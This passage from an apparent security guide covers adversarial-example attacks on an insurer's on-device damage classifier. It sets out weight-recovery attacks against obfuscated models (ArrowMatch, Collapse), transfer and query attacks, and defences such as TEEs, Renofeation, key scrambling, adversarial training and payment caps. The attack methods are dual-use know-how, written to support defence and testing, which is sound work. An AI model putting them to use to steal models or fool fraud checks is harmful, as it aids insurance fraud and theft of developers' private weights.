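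TEESlice handled between 41 and 86 images per second, on average 18 times as many as a model running entirely in the TEE, but it was between 1.4 and 12 times slower than an unprotected model. The graphics card accounted for only 3% of the running time, and the TEE's work and the transfers took up nearly all the rest.

Transfers are also a problem for large models with small trainable additions (adapters). *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that keeping every privately trained adapter in the TEE causes too much delay, and proposes hiding only the most sensitive ones. That brings back the difficulty of deciding which private weights are safe to expose.

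A developer who freezes the whole base and trains only the output layer has a simple version of TEESlice. The insurer would then have to hide only 5,124 numbers. But the model may be less accurate, since an earlier design with a public base and a private last layer lost 34% of its accuracy on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Recognising disguised weights

Obfuscation is meant to protect weights that developers trained on private data. The trusted execution environment (TEE) has to undo the obfuscation with much less computation than the layer's own multiplication would take. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the multiplication takes about n² steps per input, while reordering or rescaling the outputs takes about n. In BERT-Base, a small language model with n = 768, the difference is 768-fold. Most schemes therefore use very simple operations, such as shuffling the columns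 of the weight matrix and multiplying each column by a secret number.

Rescaling and reordering columns doesn't change their directions. Suppose a public model has columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 3.9) and (5, 0.2). The TEE multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them. The attacker sees (2.5, 0.1) and (31, 39).

The cosine of the angle between (31, 39) and the public column (3, 4) is 0.9996, while the cosine between (31, 39) and (5, 0) is only 0.62. The attacker therefore knows where the column belongs. Scaling (31, 39) down to the length of (3, 4) gives (3.11, 3.91), which is almost exactly the private weights.

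*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this idea, called ArrowMatch. After matching the columns, the attacker corrects their lengths by training on less than 1% of the original training set, labelled by the protected model. The researchers tested the attack against five obfuscation schemes, using seven datasets and four models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT. Models stolen despite obfuscation performed 1.67 times as well as those stolen from a fully hidden model, while models stolen with no protection in place performed 1.70 times as well.

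ArrowMatch works only if the attacker knows the public parent model and fine-tuning has left the directions of the weight columns mostly intact. If a model were trained from scratch, ArrowMatch would have no public columns to compare. Few developers can afford to train from scratch, so obfuscation is weakest for the most common kind of model, one fine-tuned from a public parent.

#### A disguise that changes directions

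Wang, Dong and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a secret vector to the columns before shuffling them. If wᵢ is a private column, the attacker sees

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers for that column and v is the same for every column in the layer. This changes each column's direction, and it reduced ArrowMatch almost to the fully hidden level.

The shared vector v also makes the protection vulnerable, because an attacker can detect it by analysing all the columns together. The attacker can then ignore everything that lies along v and compare the columns with the public ones in the hundreds of dimensions that remain. Liu and colleagues used this method to match at least 99.92% of the columns without querying the protected model. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

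Using many secret vectors made the attack less effective. With 512 of them on BERT-Base, the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48.05% of the time, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. But 512 is two thirds of the layer's 768 dimensions, and handling so many vectors uses up much of the saving that obfuscation is meant to provide.

ArrowCloak came with an argument that breaking it was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography. Such a claim requires showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the hard problem. Liu and colleagues found that the argument consisted only of rewriting ArrowCloak's equation to resemble the hard problem. A developer whose supplier claims cryptographic strength for an obfuscation scheme should ask for a proof that breaking the scheme would also solve a known hard problem.

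#### A common weakness

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, are special cases of one formula:

(W + S + L)DΠ.

No combination of the operations D, Π, S and L hides the directions of the columns in the private weight matrix W. D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. S alters a small number of individual weights, which barely changes a column's direction. L adds a mask built from a few shared vectors, as in ArrowCloak, so it leaves most dimensions of each column unchanged.

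The Collapse attack compares several versions of the same weights, each disguised differently, which makes it easier to separate the weights from the mask. Some schemes create these versions when they regularly change their secret keys to stop attackers from gathering information. Changing keys more often can therefore help the attacker.

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights, using three language tasks and one image task. The attacker knew the public parent and had labels for 1% of the training data. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the stolen models' accuracy was about 90% against every disguise tested, compared with 91.11% with no protection and 62.51% when the model was fully hidden.

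Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, and the tests covered the weight disguises rather than complete commercial systems. The analysis also leaves out TEEs for graphics processors and schemes that mix columns more thoroughly with more overhead.

Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. It reduced the average stealing accuracy to the fully hidden level, but in one case the attacker still did 31% better than that level. The researchers did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, so an attacker who knows about the disguise may do better.

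The disguise is also slow in their Python prototype. One of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took about 0.9 seconds, of which the graphics card needed only 5 milliseconds. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same trade-off among existing schemes, which either have security guarantees but are slow or are fast but insecure.

### From a stolen model to a fooled one

Stealing accuracy measures how well an attacker can copy a model, but the claimant wants to fool the model. To find out whether a stolen copy helps the claimant, a tester has to compute adversarial examples on the copy and count how many get the desired label from the protected model within the stated budget.

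Zhang and colleagues report part of this test in an appendix. They computed adversarial examples on their stolen copies with a seven-step gradient attack and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They counted any wrong answer as a success. The rates below cover 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| What the TEE protects | Lowest success rate | Average | Highest |
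|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.77% | 99.9% | 100% |
| The output layer | 95.15% | 99.7% | 100% |
| The largest 1% of weights | 6.27% | 88.3% | 100% |
| A random 20% of layers | 58.45% | 97.3% | 100% |
| The non-linear layers, with the other layers disguised | 64.08% | 98.2% | 100% |
| TEESlice's private slices | 1.49% | 12.0% | 26.73% |
| Everything | 4.15% | 15.4% | 27.46% |

Partitioning a trained model appears to do little to stop adversarial examples. In one case, a stolen copy classified only 36% of ordinary images correctly, yet adversarial examples made with it fooled the protected model 64% of the time. A stolen copy's low accuracy therefore does not show that the protected model is safe from adversarial examples.

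The results for TEESlice and the fully hidden model are much better, but they depend on the attacker's choice of surrogate. When the attacker instead used the architecture of the developer's original model for the surrogate, the attack's success rate against TEESlice reached 39.18% in one case.

The test also used ordinary gradient attacks on the stolen copies rather than attacks that imitate the features of another photo. Feature imitation needs no private weights and often works on models with frozen layers. TEESlice also leaves its public backbone unchanged. Its slices alter the features as they pass through the network, which might stop feature imitation, but this has not been tested, so 12% is not a safe estimate for a determined attacker.

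### When hiding is worth the cost

A developer has both the shipped model and its public parent, so it can estimate the benefit of secrecy before buying or building any protection. Suppose a white-box attack makes the insurer's model answer "dent" for 99% of scratch photos. If feature imitation with only the public parent succeeds 92% of the time, perfect secrecy would lower the attacker's success rate by at most 7 percentage points. If feature imitation succeeds 10% of the time, secrecy could lower that rate by up to 89 points, and a TEE might be worth a delay of a few seconds.

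The decision to hide the weights should take into account the queries an attacker can make. If the pre-trained base is frozen, hiding the output layer in a trusted execution environment (TEE) achieves little when the app displays precise probabilities, because an attacker could reconstruct the layer from them. Showing only the label does not slow the app down.

If the insurer froze the base model, it should expect the smaller benefit and spend the money on the model or the payment rules rather than on hiding the weights. Encrypting the file is still cheap enough to be worth doing against rivals and casual copying, but the threat model should still assume a white-box attacker.

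Unlike the developer of an offline app, the insurer could also run the model on its server, which receives every photo anyway, and remove it from the app. This would hide all the private weights without a TEE, but it would use the server's computing time, and the app could no longer give estimates without a connection. A claimant could still use the public parent to attack the server's model, but the insurer could count the attempts because each would pass through its system.

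## Changing the model so that attacks fail

Even if the insurer hides its weights perfectly or moves the model to its server, the attacker still has the public parent model. To stop that attacker, the insurer needs a model that still labels a photo correctly after the attacker has altered it.

Some defences depend on a secret. They make the shipped model differ from the public pre-trained model it was built from, or scramble its input with a key, and they work only while the attacker lacks the new weights or the key. Adversarial training and limits on payments need no secret, so they still apply after an attacker has reverse-engineered the whole app.

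### Retraining more of the parent

The simplest way to make a shipped model less like its parent is to unfreeze more layers during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues, who devised the feature-matching attack, measured what this does to accuracy on ordinary photos:

| Task | Output layer only | Best result with some layers frozen | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% | 98.00% | 75.85% |
| Irises | 88.27% | 88.22% | 81.72% |
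| Traffic signs | 62.51% | 96.16% | 94.39% |
| Flowers | 43.63% | 92.45% | 95.59% |

The face model's parent could already recognise faces, and retraining every layer lowered the model's accuracy by 23 percentage points. On traffic signs and flowers, which have less in common with the parent's task, retraining more layers made the model far more accurate, so any protection came without a loss of accuracy. The same is probably true for the insurer, provided it has enough claims photos, because a general-purpose parent is unlikely to have learned to tell scratches from dents.

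It is hard to predict how much protection retraining more layers will give. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) attacked ResNet18 image classifiers for five tasks, using only the public parent. Retraining every layer instead of only the output layer cut the average attack success rate from 92% to 56%, but the rate after full retraining ranged from 14% on flowers to 89% on dog breeds. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, which anyone would notice, so these rates are useful for comparing defences but not for estimating the risk from subtle changes.

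### Pushing the features away from the parent's

Fine-tuning may leave the features close to the parent's because nothing in ordinary training rewards moving them. The neuron-distance defence of Wang and colleagues adds such a reward. The developer starts with a normally fine-tuned model, unfreezes every layer and trains it again to

minimise the classification loss, with Σₓ ‖ |W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖ > D.

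T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the features that the parent and the shipped model compute for photo x at layer K, the last layer that the original fine-tuning left frozen. The factor |W| multiplies each feature's difference by the total strength of its connections to the next layer, so differences in influential features count for more. The developer raises the threshold D until accuracy falls too far.

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Attack success, chosen wrong label | Attack success, any wrong label |
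|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% → 95.69% | 92.6% → 30.87% | 100% → 91.45% |
| Irises | 88.27% → 91.0% | 100% → 12.6% | 100% → 94.83% |

The defence would be much more useful to the insurer, whose attacker needs the label "dent", than to a skin-cancer app, where any wrong answer could do harm. Training the face model took two hours instead of several minutes, but the developer does this only once per model.

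Wang and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no retraining. It deletes random pixels before classification, repeats this three times and takes the majority label. Deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks on faces to 30.3%, similar to the result for the neuron-distance defence, but accuracy fell to 91.4%. An attacker can also include random deletions when computing the perturbation, and so find one that still works after pixels are deleted.

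A large D does not guarantee protection. A model that added the same vector to every photo's features would satisfy the constraint, but any two photos with matching features in the parent would still match in the shipped model. The fall in targeted success shows that training did more than shift all features equally. A developer should therefore treat D as a setting to tune and judge the defence by repeating the feature-matching attack.

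Wang and colleagues saw no clear way for an attacker to counter this defense, because the attacker lacks the training photos needed to reproduce the new model. But an attacker who reads the weights from the app does not need to reproduce it. Even without the weights, an attacker could train a surrogate on similar photos under the same constraint, and the published tests do not cover that case.

### Starting from new weights

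Renofeation, the defence that Chin and colleagues propose, discards the parent's weights but keeps what they are good for. The developer gives the new model random weights and trains it to minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ Σₗ ‖Sₗ(x) − Tₗ(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over several layers l. The second term pulls the new model's features towards the parent's, which is the opposite of what the neuron-distance defence does. It is there because a model that learns from a small dataset alone is much less accurate.

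To keep the new model from copying the parent too closely, the method drops a random 10% of the features at each training step and averages snapshots of the weights taken every 500 steps. The two models then compute similar features for the training photos but can differ on other photos, including the altered ones an attacker would submit.

The results for MobileNetV2, the insurer's type of model, are averages over five tasks:

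| Training method | Accuracy | Attack success from the parent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that keeps features close to the parent's | 83.0% | 50.75% |
| Renofeation | 80.5% | 6.86% |
| Random weights, no use of the parent | 68.1% | 7.16% |

An attack computed on the parent model succeeded no more often against a model trained with Renofeation than against a model unrelated to the parent. On ResNet18, starting from random weights cut the attack's average success rate from 74% to 32%, and adding noise cut it further to 7%.

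Most of the loss in accuracy came from dog breeds, where accuracy fell from 84.86% to 76.42%. The parent model had trained on a much larger collection that included those same dog photos, and the small dataset could not replace that training. With only a third of the training photos, Renofeation on ResNet18 was between 0.8 and 7.7 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuning. Training also takes 90,000 steps instead of 30,000.

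Chin and colleagues tested one attack, which drives a single feature of the parent to an extreme value, and they counted any wrong label as a success. An attacker who imitates the features of a dent photo might do better, because Renofeation trains the new model to compute features similar to the parent's for ordinary photos. The insurer would have to test that attack before relying on the 7%.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

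MaungMaung and colleagues instead rely on a secret key. The developer divides each training photo into square blocks and rearranges the colour values within every block in the same order, which the key determines. The developer then fine-tunes the public parent on the scrambled photos. The app scrambles each new photo with the same key before the model classifies it. The attacker knows the method, the parent and the training data, but not the key.

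#### Four pixels

For example, a key of 3, 1, 4, 2 puts a block's third value first, followed by its first, fourth and second. If the block's values are 10, 200, 30 and 120, the model receives 30, 10, 120 and 200.

Suppose the loss rises if the four numbers the model receives go up, down, up and down, and each change affects the loss equally. An attacker may change every pixel by 4. An attacker who has the key can trace each number back to its pixel, but one who doesn't might assume that the pixels are still in their original order.

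| Attacker | Altered pixels | What the model receives | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 6, 196, 34, 124 | 34, 6, 124, 196 | 4 of 4 |
| Assumes the original order | 14, 196, 34, 116 | 34, 14, 116, 196 | 2 of 4 |

In the second case, the two helpful changes and the two harmful ones cancel out, so the loss does not change. Four values can be ordered in only 24 ways, but the 48 values in a colour block of 4 by 4 pixels can be ordered in more than 10⁶¹ ways.

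#### Accuracy with and without an attack

The experiments used ImageNet and a vision transformer with 86.57 million weights, far more than MobileNetV2 has. The unprotected model classified 85.10% of ordinary photos correctly, but none after an attack that changed pixel values by up to 4 out of 255. After full fine-tuning on photos scrambled in 4-by-4 blocks, the model classified 83.40% of ordinary photos correctly, and 78.76% under the more successful of the two attacks tested.

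Full fine-tuning took 15 hours on four data-centre graphics cards. MaungMaung and colleagues also tried LoRA, which needs less computation and changed only 1.38 million weights. The guessed-key attack that defeated it with 16-pixel blocks also cut accuracy to 7.62% with 8-pixel blocks and 51.56% with 4-pixel blocks. The researchers suspect that LoRA did not fully adapt the model's first layer to the scrambling. If so, the model may have depended so little on its key that the attack could work even with a wrong guess.

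#### When the key ships inside the app

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) introduced this kind of scrambling and required a key that the attacker cannot extract and the developer can easily replace. An ordinary app cannot meet the first condition because it has to scramble photos on the claimant's phone, which puts the key in that phone's memory.

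An attacker with both the key and the weights can put the gradient back into pixel order, as in the first row of the four-pixel table, and attack as usual. Fine-tuning on scrambled photos gives the model no other protection against small changes, so accuracy under attack should drop to about 0%, as it does for the unprotected model.

Storing the key in a TEE would not be enough either, because the attacker can still use the app. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) tested a transformer with a single key on CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255. It classified 97.69% of ordinary photos correctly and 93.78% of those altered by a gradient attack that lacked the key. Under Square Attack, which tries changes and checks the model's scores, accuracy fell to 0.43%. Square Attack doesn't need the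 key, because the system scrambles every photo the attacker submits.

The earlier study by AprilPyone and Kiya found that query attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on CIFAR-10 against 4-by-4 pixel shuffling, a much better result for the defence. But their attacker queried the model with a wrong key, and they explicitly assumed that the attacker never sees answers computed with the right key. An app that displays its scores breaks this assumption, because it shows such answers to every customer. If the app showed only the label, the attacker would at least have to use a slower method.

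Iijima and colleagues propose training four models, each with a different key, and averaging the scores of three or four of them, chosen at random for each query. This raised accuracy to 76.29% under the full set of attacks, including Square Attack. But there are only five possible combinations, so an attacker with unlimited private attempts could submit each photo repeatedly and average the answers. The insurer would also have to fit four models into its app.

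Two other papers give reason for caution about secret transformations. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) proposes a stronger version of the key-based defence and acknowledges that carefully designed attacks can bypass the earlier one. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) shows that an attacker could easily recover the secret behind a different defence of this type. A key makes more sense on a server, as with Google's Magika.

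### Combining three encoders

A defence from February 2026 works on the parent itself. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* describes ZePAD, which replaces one public encoder (the part of a model that computes features) with three:

1. The developer takes two public encoders that learned from unlabelled photos by different methods, and fine-tunes both on altered photos.
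2. The developer trains a third encoder from scratch, using only the task's own unaltered photos.
3. Each encoder gets its own output layers. The system averages the three sets of probabilities and gives more weight to the more confident ones.

An encoder whose highest probability is m gets a weight proportional to m·e^{3(m − 0.5)}. Highest probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give weights of about 70%, 19% and 12%. The idea is that the third encoder will be most confident about ordinary photos, and the first two about altered ones.

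In the main tests, the attacker knew how one of the public encoders had been trained and on what data, but not the task. The attack allowed changes of up to 10 out of 255 and aimed for any wrong label. The figures below are averages over 11 public encoders trained on CIFAR-10:

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% → 93.57% | 22.41% → 78.27% |
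| Traffic signs | 79.18% → 94.51% | 17.22% → 74.93% |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 63.09% → 73.41% | 33.15% → 62.48% |
| House numbers | 66.41% → 94.59% | 13.11% → 86.97% |

On these averages, the method loses no accuracy on ordinary photos, as its name implies, but one CIFAR-10 model lost 3.83 percentage points. Much of the gain elsewhere comes from the third encoder. In a test on animal photos, removing it lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.01%.

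The same test suggests that variety among the encoders matters more than training on altered photos. Combining three encoders without such training raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 59.40%, and adding the training raised it to 74.71%. Protection weakens as the changes to the photos get larger. For five of the encoders, average accuracy under attack fell from 79.46% with changes of 10 out of 255 to 57.75% with changes of 16 out of 255.

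The paper's "white-box" attacker is weaker than the term normally implies. This attacker has both public encoders as their publishers released them, but not the fine-tuned versions, the third encoder or the output layers. Average accuracy against this attacker was between 52.35% and 89.10%, depending on the task. Someone who unpacks the insurer's app would have the missing parts and could search for one perturbation that fools the weighted average. The researchers did not test that attack or attacks that aim for a chosen label. They extended the defence to image search, but not to object detection or outlining objects.

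On a powerful desktop graphics card, ZePAD took 32% longer than one encoder and used 2.3 times as much memory. Such a card can run the three encoders largely in parallel. A phone may have to run them mostly one after another, so ZePAD could take closer to three times as long as one encoder.

### A different model for each device

All these defences fail if one person extracts the weights and shares them. Giving each phone its own model should limit the damage, because a photo made to fool one copy may not fool another. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites a finding by Tanaka and colleagues that scrambling with different keys can reduce the transfer of attacks between models, even models of the same design.

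The copies would still share a parent model. In experiments by MaungMaung and colleagues, the attacker's surrogate had the same parent as the target but a different key, as two customers' models would. Photos altered to fool that surrogate barely affected the fully fine-tuned models, but they fooled the LoRA model with 16-by-16 blocks almost every time. Fine-tuning methods that need little computation, such as LoRA, are the obvious way to produce thousands of variants, but they can leave all of them open to the same attack.

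Suppose that the insurer distributes k variants equally and the attacker recovers one. If attacks succeed 99% of the time on the recovered variant and transfer to the others at a rate t, the success rate on a random customer's phone is

0.99/k + t(1 − 1/k).

With ten variants and t = 30%, this is 37%. Using a thousand variants lowers it only to 30%, and with a transfer rate of 90% it would be about 90% in either case. Once there are a few variants, the insurer gains more from making them less alike than from adding more.

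Like per-device keys, this helps mainly when the attacker and the victim have different phones. It helps less against the insurer's claimants, because a tool that can extract one copy of the model can probably extract them all. The fraud ring can no longer sell a finished photo editor that works for everyone, but it can sell one that first extracts the model from the customer's phone, and a claimant willing to run it is no worse off than before.

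### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered photos by including them in its training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small even after the worst change within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attack uses the model's current weights to alter each batch of photos in several gradient steps, bringing the loss close to its maximum. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the altered photos. Because the attack has complete access to the model during training, the model's resistance to attacks does not depend on keeping the weights secret.

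Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photos. Suppose the insurer's model tells a dent from a scratch partly by broad shading, which differs by 20 colour steps, and partly by a faint texture in the paint, which differs by 3. An attacker who may change each colour value by up to 4 steps can erase or reverse the texture. Adversarial training therefore trains the model not to use the texture, although it would have helped with honest customers' photos.

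In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests on CIFAR-10, a model trained with a fast version of adversarial training classified 83.80% of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 95.45% for a normally trained ResNet18. When an attack changed pixel values by up to 8 out of 255, the adversarially trained model still classified 46.44% of photos correctly, while the normally trained model failed on every photo in the same kind of attack. Large models do better. The best one in the comparison by MaungMaung and colleagues scored 78.92% on ordinary ImageNet photos and 59.56% on photos altered by up to 4 out of 255. A small model has fewer weights to fit both ordinary and altered photos, so a phone developer should not expect to match those scores.

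*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* gives more recent figures for a small model, comparing ways of adversarially fine-tuning a public ResNet18 encoder. The undefended model was right on 66.14% of ordinary photos and 46.23% of altered ones. The standard method scored 22.19% and 19.04%, so adversarial training that isn't adjusted for a pre-trained model can be worse than no defence, even under attack. Gen-AF, a newer method designed for public encoders, scored 68.69% and 62.28%. The attacks were made using only the public encoder, so none of these figures measures robustness against an attacker with the shipped weights.

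Chin and colleagues got better results with ResNet18. Adversarial training combined with their two sources of noise left average accuracy at 83% and cut the success rate of parent-only attacks from 74% to 33%. Renofeation cut it to 7%, because it addresses that attacker specifically. A developer who is sure that attackers will never get the deployed weights may therefore prefer Renofeation, while adversarial training is more useful to one who ships them in a readable file.

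The extra computation happens during training and does not slow down the phone. An attack with k steps needs about k extra passes through the model for each training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much computation. If normal fine-tuning takes the insurer 20 minutes, this version takes almost four hours. Chin and colleagues used three attack steps but trained for twice as long, which took about eight times as much computation as normal training.

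The protection covers only the kinds of changes that the developer trained against. Iijima and colleagues note that models trained against changes with a limit on the largest single change (ℓ∞) can still fail when the attacker limits the total change (ℓ1) instead. The insurer would also have to consider stickers, crops and photographs taken in different lighting, none of which fits within a limit on pixel changes.

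### Limiting what one wrong label can do

Even with 60% accuracy under attack, the insurer would still pay many false claims. It can reduce the loss further by changing the rules its server follows when it receives a label. These rules work whatever the attacker knows about the model.

The insurer could automatically pay only the scratch amount, whether the label is "scratch" or "dent", and add the remaining €400 after a repair. Altering a photo would then bring in no extra money by itself. Honest customers with dents would wait longer for part of their money. A dishonest garage could still send an invoice for a dent that never existed, so someone independent of the garage would have to inspect some of the cars.

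A cap is less disruptive. If each customer can receive only one automatic dent payment a year, a fraud ring that has spent €10,000 on its attack needs at least 25 insured customers to recover the money at €400 each. The cap depends on how well the insurer can recognise the same person behind several accounts. Unlike a more robust model, the cap also limits losses from photos of a neighbour's dented car.

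A second check helps to the extent that it fails on different claims from the first. In the earlier example, an altered photo had a 25.2% chance of causing an overpayment. A second check that misses 20% of those cases lowers the chance to 5%. If the check is another model with the same parent, and photos that fool the first model also fool it 90% of the time, the chance is still 23%. Evidence that does not come from the photo, such as the car's claims history or an inspection, is less likely to fail for the same reason. A model trained separately from a different parent falls in between, since Wang and colleagues warn that attackers have fooled several models at once by attacking them jointly.

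Updates let the insurer respond after an attack has appeared. The insurer can change a payment rule on its server within minutes, but a new model affects only claims sent from the new version of the app. The server therefore has to refuse labels from old versions, or the attacker will keep using one. The insurer can check whether retraining would set attackers back by testing the new model on the adversarial photos it made for the old one. If 80% still fool the new model, retraining from the same parent model has achieved little, and the insurer should change the parent or the training method.

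### What each defence depends on

| Defence | Most fragile assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining more layers | The attacker has only the parent and cannot train a similar surrogate | Attacks can work as well as on a model with frozen layers |
| Neuron-distance defence | The attacker cannot get or imitate the new weights | Distance from the parent no longer matters, because the attacker does not need the parent |
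| Renofeation | The attacker has only the parent's weights | The model has no known protection against direct attack |
| Secret key | The attacker can neither read the key nor make many queries through the app | Accuracy under attack can fall to almost zero |
| ZePAD | The attacker has only the public encoders | One perturbation may fool all three encoders; nobody has measured how often |
| A different model for each device | Attacks on one copy do not transfer, and attackers cannot read the copy they need to fool | One recovered copy, or one extraction tool, serves every attacker |
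| Adversarial training | The attacker stays within the kind and size of change used in training | The model may do little better than an ordinary one |
| Payment caps | The insurer can tell when several accounts belong to one attacker | Losses grow with the number of accounts |
| Independent checks | The checks do not fail on the same claims as the model | The second check adds cost but stops few false payments |
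| Updates | Old attacks fail on the new model, and the server refuses old versions | The attacker carries on with the same photos or the same app |

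## Testing the defence against the stated attacker

Most of these defences depend on something the attacker lacks, such as a key or the fine-tuned weights. A developer needs to know how well the defence works before the attacker obtains it and how badly the defence fails afterwards. A single attack success rate measures only one of these cases, so the tester has to repeat the attack, giving the attacker a progressively better model each time.

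### Before the first attack

The tester should write down the goal, the perturbation budget and the harm before running anything, to avoid the temptation to adjust them once results come in. In the insurer example, the attacker's goal is to have a photo of a scratch labelled "dent". An attack succeeds only if a test copy of the payment server approves the larger sum. The budget is 8 out of 255, assuming that the server filters out noisy photos but lets through pixel changes up to that size.

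The insurer also has to decide in advance what attack success rate it can accept, since a rate that sounds low may still do serious harm. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The attacker prints ballots with bubbles that look empty but are meant to be read as marked. In the paper's worked example, 12% of voters leave a two-candidate race blank, the machine misreads 10% of the altered bubbles, and 30% of affected voters submit their ballot anyway when the machine finds two votes in the race and returns it. The result shifts by about 2.5 percentage points, enough to reverse a two-point margin.

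The insurer tests the defence on 400 photos of scratches, each from a different car. It uses only photos that the model labels correctly both before and after the defence is added, so it doesn't have to subtract errors that the model would make without an attack.

### Four models to attack from

The tester computes attacks on each of these models and submits the altered photos to the shipped one:

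1. An unrelated public model, with a different design and different training data. Its success rate shows how easily the shipped model falls for attacks that make no use of its origin.
2. The public parent. The increase over the unrelated model is what the parent's weights are worth to an attacker.
3. An adapted surrogate. The tester fine-tunes the parent on similar photos, copying the developer's method as closely as an outsider could.
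4. The shipped weights, together with any secret key. This rate applies once the secret is out.

Random noise of the same size is a useful control. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 noise patterns on each photo.

The tester needs a strong attack for every model on the list. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, a standard many-step attack fooled MobileNetV2 33.6% of the time, while the best attack fooled it 98.6% of the time. Against a vision transformer, the rates were 7.5% and 90.6%. These were ordinary ImageNet models, and any wrong label counted, so the rates don't carry over to the insurer. But a tester who tried only the standard attack would have badly underestimated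 the risk from an unrelated model. The tester should include feature matching when attacking from the parent, because it did far better in earlier studies than attacks on the parent's own labels.

Tests should assume that every attacker knows how the defence works, but not its secret. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested such an attacker in 2017 solely to show that some defences failed even then, and they now discourage others from citing that work to justify similar tests. The LoRA model of MaungMaung and colleagues, for example, withstood an attacker who ignored the defence but not one who built a surrogate model with a guessed key.

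### When the gradient misleads the tester

An attack can fail because the tester followed a bad gradient, even when many adversarial examples exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can cause this. The defence may include a step with no useful gradient, make random choices so that each gradient reflects only one of them, or repeat a computation so many times that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

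Thermometer encoding, one of the defences tested, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless to the attacker. The attacker can get around this by using the real encoding to compute the model's answer and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

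Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under its designers' own white-box attack, which changed pixel values by about 8 out of 255. Attacks computed on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can use those attacks too, so this result should have been a warning that the white-box test was too weak. When Athalye and colleagues corrected the attack's gradient, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model easier to fool.

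Another defence resized and padded each photo at random. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they thought attacking a much larger set of random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they required each photo to fool the model ten times out of ten.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The attacks could not push the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below their claimed robustness.

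A model can also have misleading gradients without any defence. The usual loss has the gradient

p − y

with respect to the model's scores, where p lists the probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other. Suppose a two-label model scores the correct label 110 higher than the other. The wrong label then has a probability of e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent such a small number and stores 0 instead. Now p equals y, the gradient is exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

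This happened to Mahmood and colleagues with their ballot classifiers. For one network, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. They fixed this by computing the loss from the raw scores instead of the probabilities. The insurer should therefore attack its undefended model first. If a white-box attack fails there, the tester has to repair the attack before using it to judge a defence.

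### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt enough

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. Almost no defence papers tested one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed.

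A common mistake in the original tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole defence at once where they could, looked for the one or two components it depended on, and checked that a higher loss meant a more successful attack. They often used feature matching to get past defences that detect altered photos.

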